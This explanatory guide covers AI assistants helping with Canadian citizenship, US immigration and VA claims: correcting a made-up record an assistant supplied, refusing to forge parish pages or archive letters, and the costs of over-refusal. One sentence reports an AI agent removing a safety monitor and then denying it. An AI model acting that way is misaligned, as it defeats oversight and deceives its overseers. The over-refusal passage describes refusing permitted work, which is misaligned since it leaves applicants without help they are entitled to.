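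Robert's birth certificate raises a privacy concern that an 1891 census page doesn't, because he is alive and the certificate shows his mother's maiden name, which some banks still use as a security question. The assistant can draft the explanation about James without seeing the certificate. A veteran should black out his Social Security number and leave out medical pages unrelated to his back. An assistant should ask only for the pages it needs, and tell a user who is about to send the whole folder that it doesn't need everything.

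### When to see a licensed adviser

An assistant can explain published rules and help with a draft, but it can't represent anyone. In US immigration applications, only lawyers and accredited representatives can do that. Canada also limits paid citizenship advice to licensed professionals.

Federal law forbids unaccredited companies to charge veterans for filing a VA claim, but Congress removed the criminal penalties in 2006. Advocates told Task & Purpose that removing them let the business spread. VA has experts who help for free. The companies buy ads to appear first when a veteran searches for an advocate, so an assistant that passes on the top search results could refer the veteran to one of them. The assistant should check that anyone it names is accredited.

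Most people with a simple file don't need a lawyer. Ellen has official certificates for three generations and one well-documented gap, so she can probably apply by herself. That would change if she found that James had become a US citizen before Francis was born, because he might then have lost his status as a British subject. It would also change if IRCC questioned her documents or sent her a letter like Bridget Burnett's. In a US immigration case, a user who has an arrest, an old removal order or an earlier application with different facts should see a lawyer before filing anything else. A veteran whose claim was denied should see an accredited representative while there is still time to choose among the ways to challenge the denial.

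The assistant can still help at that point, because a lawyer who receives the search log, the labeled facts and a list of unresolved conflicts will need fewer paid hours to understand the case.

### When a false source turns up after filing

Suppose Ellen has already applied, and her letter mentions an 1893 confirmation record for James that an assistant supplied and nobody checked. The parish later writes that its register has no such entry. If the assistant is the first to notice the problem, it should tell her at the top of its answer and say which statement in her letter is wrong, rather than quietly drop the record from the next draft.

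Next they have to find every place where the record was used. It may be in the letter, the log, an email to an archive and a cousin's application that copied hers. In a veteran's case, the doctor may also have received it and needs to be told, because the doctor's opinion could depend on it.

The solicitor in the Munir case couldn't do this. When the judges asked which other cases his old template had affected, he said he thought it was one or two, but he had deleted the template and couldn't say what kind of document it was. Ellen should keep the conversation in which the citation first appeared, even if it is embarrassing.

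Then she corrects the file openly:

> In my letter of November 23, 2026, I wrote that an 1893 confirmation record names James Doyle. The parish has now told me that its register has no such entry (email attached), so I withdraw that statement. An AI assistant gave me the reference and I did not check it. My search log also lists this record, so I attach a corrected log. The three records of his birthplace that I sent do not depend on the confirmation record.

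She shouldn't call it a typing error or replace it with a similar record she has found since, which is roughly what the lawyers in *LNU* did. She should also explain only what she knows. If she can't trace the error, "I don't know where this reference came from" is safer than a firm denial like the one in the "Horleston" case.

How an applicant makes a correction depends on the authority. In US immigration cases, an applicant who adds to or replaces the original claims must file the new version in the same way as the first and acknowledge it under oath. Once VA has decided a claim, the applicant has to submit new evidence through one of its formal review options. If the false record supported something the applicant had to prove, a lawyer should read the correction before the applicant sends it, but within days, since a decision could arrive in the meantime. An applicant who withdraws a US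 immigration application instead of correcting it can't take the withdrawal back, and the facts of the old application remain relevant to any new one.

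## When to refuse, and what to offer instead

The confirmation record in Ellen's letter was an honest mistake, and she withdrew it. She would be in much more trouble if she had asked the assistant to make the record, or had learned that it was false and left it in. US and Canadian law mostly treat an honest mistake differently from a knowing falsehood, although an honest applicant isn't always safe.

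### What a false statement can cost

These rules concern material facts, which are roughly those that could affect the decision.

| What the person wants | If the false statement was an honest mistake | If it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| US visa or green card | The application may fail, but there is no fraud finding | Barred for life, unless the person gets a waiver |
| US citizenship by naturalization | Usually safe if the person met every requirement | A court can revoke the citizenship |
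| Canadian visa or permanent residence | Possible five-year bar, with a narrow exception | Five-year bar |
| Canadian citizenship | Generally no revocation without an intent to mislead | Revocation, and up to five years in prison |
| US veterans' benefits | VA can correct the award | Prosecution or, for some people abroad, loss of all benefits |

Canada's immigration rule is the hardest on people who make honest mistakes. Section 40 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act applies to anyone who "directly or indirectly" misrepresents or withholds a material fact that could cause an error, and it doesn't mention intent. The courts make a narrow exception for people who honestly and reasonably believed they weren't misrepresenting anything. If a chatbot invented a job in an applicant's work history, the applicant would have to explain why it was reasonable not to notice.

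Ellen's application falls under the Citizenship Act instead. A certificate would only confirm that she is already a citizen by law. If James was born in Ireland, no baptismal record can make her Canadian. If he was born in New Brunswick, a forged record would gain her nothing, and she would risk a refusal, a recalled certificate and a criminal charge.

In the United States, a court can revoke a naturalized citizen's citizenship if they concealed a material fact or willfully misrepresented one. It can also revoke citizenship that was "illegally procured", which includes cases where the person failed to meet a requirement, even if they told no lie.

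"Willful" means the person knew the statement was false, so carelessness alone isn't enough. But this gives little protection to people who sign a form without reading it. In *Matter of Valdez* (2018), the Board of Immigration Appeals held that a signature creates a strong presumption that the signer knows what the application contains. Applicants can rebut the presumption by showing that someone deceived them, but not by saying they chose not to read the form. It is unclear whether they could blame a chatbot in the same way. If the assistant had warned the applicant that nobody had checked a record, the saved conversation would make it harder to claim that the error was innocent.

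Section 6103 of the US veterans' benefits law takes away nearly all benefits from anyone who knowingly submits a false statement or paper in a claim. Since 1959, it has mostly exempted people who lived in a US state or territory at the time, who face prosecution instead. A veteran living in Manila can therefore lose benefits under this rule, while a veteran living in Boston who told the same lie would not.

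### The rise in US denaturalization suits

The Justice Department (2026) announced in October that it had sued to revoke the citizenship of 40 people between August 21 and October 2. Attorney General Todd Blanche called this the largest such effort in modern history. By a widely reported count, the department filed about 11 such cases a year between 1990 and 2017.

The suits still affect fewer than one in 500,000 of the country's more than 20 million naturalized citizens. The department says all 40 people are accused of serious offenses, such as spying for a foreign government, manslaughter and sexual assault. One of them, Yusmary Duran Mejia, became a citizen in 2018 and was convicted two years later of conspiracy to launder money. She had admitted she joined the scheme before she naturalized. The government alleges that she hid this and lacked the good moral character the law requires.

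The government has to prove these allegations by clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it is targeting people over a misread census page. If a worried naturalized citizen asks about an old error, the assistant should explain this, and suggest a lawyer if the error was about something that mattered to the application.

### What the developers' rules say

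Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to create, buy or sell falsified documents, such as government documents and employment records. It also forbids impersonating real people or organizations to mislead others about where something came from. A forged letter from an archive would break both rules. The current version took effect on November 12, and the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications.

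The policy adds two requirements for high-risk uses, including preparing legal documents for an individual to sign or file. A qualified person must review the work and be able to change it, and the individual must know that AI was involved. These requirements clearly cover a company that sells AI-drafted citizenship applications. They fit Ellen less well, because she is using the assistant for her own case and nobody else is advising her. If they applied to her, she would have to find a professional for a task the government lets her do alone.

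Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave. Its very high standard of honesty covers only Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else depends on the likely harm. Under the constitution, unhelpful answers also have real downsides. When Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do the work badly.

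OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new edition is organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes two that matter here. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions. One foreseeable consequence of forging a baptism record is that an officer will rely on it.

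Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. The new text adds that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An assistant that won't forge a parish page therefore shouldn't write instructions for an image generator to forge one.

The example closest to Ellen's case comes from an older edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025). A user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. In the approved answer, the model declines, then offers help with appealing the insurer's decision or finding a patient advocate. OpenAI lists a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation. Under the same edition, the model should refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, but assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear. It should never ask about someone's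 intentions just to decide whether to refuse.

Written rules are weak evidence of what a model will do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Public tests of whether current assistants will forge an archival record are hard to find. A useful test would pair requests that differ only in purpose, such as a baptismal page for a family reunion booklet and the same page for a citizenship file. It would count refusals of legitimate requests as well as help with forgeries, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should include longer conversations in which the user first gets a labeled picture for the booklet and later asks for the same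 picture without the label.

### A baptismal page "as it would have looked"

In most hard cases, an assistant can decide whether to produce an item by asking if it would still serve its purpose if the officer knew exactly how the applicant got it. The assistant can draft a letter from Ellen's records, but it should refuse to draw a parish page, because the officer would not accept the page as a record after learning where it came from.

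Suppose Ellen asks the assistant to create an image of the missing 1881 page, showing James's baptism, for her application. The assistant should refuse, even if James was baptized in Chatham that August. The officer would mistake the image for a record that a priest wrote at the time. If IRCC noticed the forgery, it might also stop trusting the three genuine records of James's birthplace.

The refusal can be short:

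> I can't make a parish page for the application, because the officer would take it for a real record. You don't need one to explain the gap. The parish has confirmed that the pages are missing, and you have three other records of James's birthplace. Shall I check that your letter covers both points?

It doesn't accuse Ellen of fraud. She may simply think of the image as a reconstruction, like a replacement for a torn photograph.

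If she wants the same image for a family album, the assistant should help. It should put a label inside the picture, across the writing, such as "Imagined in 2026. No baptismal record of James Doyle has been found," because a caption underneath would soon get lost. A cousin might then upload the picture to an online family tree, and a few years later another assistant could find it and cite it as a source. The assistant should also leave out the parish seal, any page number and the name of a real priest, since the album doesn't need these details and they would help a forger.

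A request with no stated purpose is a harder case. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the assistant would assume the best, which is reasonable when a stranger asks for a Victorian baptismal page. But if Ellen has discussed her citizenship file for two months in the same conversation, the assistant has good reason to think the page is for that file. It can offer the labeled version without questioning her. That version is all she needs for an album, and she will probably object to the label only if she wanted the page for something else.

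### A letter in the archive's name

The New Brunswick archives may take weeks to reply, and an impatient applicant might ask an assistant for a letter on the archives' letterhead stating that they found no record. Such a letter is evidence only because an archivist searched the registers. Without that search, it is a false statement attributed to a real institution, even if a search would have found nothing.

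The assistant can write the request to the archive instead, and make it easy to answer by listing the spellings, years and types of record to search. It can even include a few lines for the archivist to complete, as long as the result is left blank:

> We searched [records] for [names and spellings], covering [years]. Result: [  ].

IRCC accepts an ordinary email from the archive, so the reply doesn't need a letterhead. If the applicant has to file before the archive answers, the application can include the unanswered request and its date. This is weaker evidence than a reply, but it is true and shows that the applicant tried to get the record.

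### A changed birth year

James's marriage record gives his age as 27, but he should have been 25 or 26. Changing one digit on the scan would make all Ellen's records agree, and she might feel she was only correcting a clerk's mistake.

The assistant should refuse to change the digit. Ellen believes the age is wrong, but the officer is entitled to see what the clerk wrote and judge for himself whether it is correct. The change would also gain her little, since the note she already has explains the difference. The assistant can brighten a faded scan so that she can read it, provided she sends the original image.

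A false birth date can cause years of trouble even when it turns out not to matter. The US government tried to take citizenship from Juozas Kungys, a Lithuanian immigrant, partly because he had given a false date and place of birth. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that the government had not proved these falsehoods material. But it also held that lying under oath to get an immigration benefit can show bad moral character even if the lie was immaterial, and it sent the case back to the lower court. (That rule covers spoken testimony, so it would apply to an interview and not to a form.)

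The assistant should correct its own errors immediately. If it typed 1880 on the form when Ellen's records point to 1881 or 1882, changing the year makes the form more accurate.

### A witness who has not spoken

In this invented example, the veteran with the bad back tells the assistant that his Army friend Bill "will sign anything". He asks for a statement in which Bill says he saw the truck in the ditch.

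In this one, the veteran would be supplying his own supporting evidence. It can look harmless because Bill may well have seen what happened, and he can read the statement before he signs. But Bill is old and wants to help, so he may sign a detail he doesn't remember. Bill would then be the one who had made a false statement to the government.

The assistant can write Bill a short letter that asks what he remembers about the winter of 1957, without describing the accident. If Bill can't type, someone else can take down his answers over the phone and read them back to him. If Bill has died, the veteran can include what Bill told him in his own statement and say when they talked, though an old letter from Bill would be better.

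### An unhelpful record left out

Leaving something out is harder to judge than making something up, because every applicant chooses which records to send. Ellen doesn't have to send a second copy of the 1891 census or the baptism record of a different James Doyle.

Suppose instead that the 1910 US census lists her James as born in Ireland, and the address and family leave no doubt that the entry is his. She asks the assistant to leave the record out. The laws described above cover concealing or withholding information as well as lying, and James's birthplace is the main thing she has to prove. The assistant should explain this to her and offer to draft a paragraph on why the 1891 census deserves more weight. It should refuse to write "Every record I have found gives New Brunswick", because that is false.

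If she still wants to leave the census page out and claim nothing about it, reasonable people can disagree about what the assistant should do. In court, each side usually presents its own evidence and leaves the other to find the rest, but an applicant to IRCC has no opponent, and the officer may never see the 1910 page. It is safer for the assistant to stop drafting the argument about James's birthplace and suggest that she ask a lawyer whether she must disclose the page. It can keep working on the certificates for Francis, Robert and herself, which the census doesn't affect.

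The decision is simpler when a form asks a direct question. If James became a US citizen before Francis was born, and the form asks whether James ever naturalized elsewhere, a blank or a "no" is a false answer, and the assistant should not complete the form that way.

The veteran might have a 1975 note in which a doctor blamed his back pain on moving a refrigerator. If he hides the note from the doctor who writes his medical opinion, the opinion will rest on an incomplete history, and VA could reject it when the note is found. He should show the note to the doctor, who may or may not conclude that moving the refrigerator aggravated an older injury.

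### File now and verify later

People who ask to file before they have checked everything often have a good reason, such as a deadline, an illness or a 34-month queue. The assistant shouldn't refuse to help with an incomplete application. It should separate what the applicant has checked from what she hasn't, and put only the checked information into statements she signs.

Ellen, for example, could file with the census page and the two certificates while the diocesan archive is still searching. She would say in her letter that she has asked for the missing pages and will forward the reply. She would leave out an unchecked reference to an 1893 confirmation. She could truthfully write that a website mentions the confirmation and that she hasn't seen the record, but an officer would give that almost no weight.

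A veteran who isn't ready to file a claim can send VA an "intent to file", which generally gives him a year to complete the claim while keeping the earlier date for any payments. An assistant that only tells him to slow down could cost him months of benefits.

If Ellen hears all this and still prefers to file a thin but truthful application, that is her decision. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in the new Model Spec that warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. The assistant should tell her the risks once and then help her file it.

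### The case against refusing too much

When a chatbot refuses to help, a wealthy applicant can call a lawyer, but someone who can't afford one may give up or pay an unlicensed company that will write whatever might get the application approved. Many of these people lack records through no fault of their own. The veteran's records burned in the St. Louis fire, and James was born before there was a system for registering his birth.

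Refusals could also affect some groups more than others. An assistant that looks for signs of fraud might treat broken English, a surname with four spellings or a country with few surviving registers as suspicious. These are common among honest applicants, and the people they apply to need the most help. A cautious assistant might have told the Couzens family, for example, that their records were too inconsistent to use.

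Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to recreate a lost family record, and 30 of them intend to submit it as real. Refusing everyone fails the 970 with an innocent purpose and doesn't stop the 30, who can use ordinary image software. Providing a clearly labeled picture serves nearly all of the 970, and the 30 would have to alter it before submitting it.

This is a strong argument against refusing to discuss lost records, but it doesn't justify forging one. The applicant is the person most likely to suffer from a forgery, and may have had a good case without it. Poor applicants are also the least able to pay for the lawyer they would need after a finding of fraud.

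Fraud hurts later claimants too. A veteran's own doctor can record the medical findings for a claim on a form called a disability benefits questionnaire. In *Statement of Cheryl L. Mason*, Mason (2025), VA's inspector general, testified that the department took the public forms off its website in April 2020, partly because her office was concerned about fraud. Congress then ordered VA to restore them, and 69 were back in March 2021, after eleven months in which honest veterans couldn't download them.

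The assistant should refuse to help with a false item but keep working on the rest of the claim. It should give more help with the search and the explanation to applicants who are poor or have lost records in a fire. If an applicant insists on including a forgery, the assistant should stop working on that application until the applicant removes the forgery, because better writing around a false page makes the page more convincing.

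### When honest claims look suspicious

VA still worries about fraud in the questionnaires. Mason testified that VA's checks are very limited and don't protect against a doctor who takes part in the fraud. Her office had also found that VA staff failed to use some questionnaires that were good enough to decide a claim.

In early 2026, VA official James Smith II told Congress about the planned screening tool, which would look for gaps in the signature block and for distant examiners. Reports conflicted on whether it would use AI. According to *AI, the VA, and Fraud*, from the Military Officers Association of America, the newspaper Stars and Stripes first reported that VA would use AI to look for exaggerated or invented medical evidence. A VA spokesman told Task & Purpose that it was "not an AI tool". A follow-up article then reported that the underlying program has AI features but that VA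 would not use them for the review.

These accounts can be reconciled. Smith called it a "Power BI tool", and Power BI is a Microsoft data analysis program with AI features. VA could use it to sort forms by simple rules without using those features.

Smith and the spokesman also disagreed about old claims. Smith said the tool could analyze more than a million questionnaires going back to 2010, while the spokesman called it "forward-looking only" and said VA would not revisit finished ones. MOAA describes a plan to collect data from the forms so that VA can spot false claims in future filings, which would fit both statements. Veterans with old forms still have to rely on VA's assurance that it won't reopen them.

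A plain rule about distance can also flag honest veterans, so it hardly matters to them whether the tool uses AI. Suppose 2% of a million questionnaires are fraudulent, and the tool flags 80% of those along with 5% of the honest ones. VA has published no such rates, but with these numbers the tool would flag 16,000 fraudulent forms and 49,000 honest ones, so about three out of four flagged forms would be honest. If VA keeps its promise not to reduce or deny claims because of the tool, the main harm will be worry and perhaps delay. Lindsay Church of Minority Veterans of America told Task & Purpose that automated review could misread personal information and lead to denials, and that veterans should be able to opt out.

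An assistant can lower the risk of a false alarm without hiding anything. Before the veteran sends the form, the assistant can check that the doctor has completed every part of the signature block, and draft a message to the doctor if something is missing. If the examination took place by video, the veteran can say so in a covering note and attach the appointment confirmation. But if he asks the assistant to replace the doctor's address with one closer to his home, it should refuse, even if every medical finding on the form is true.
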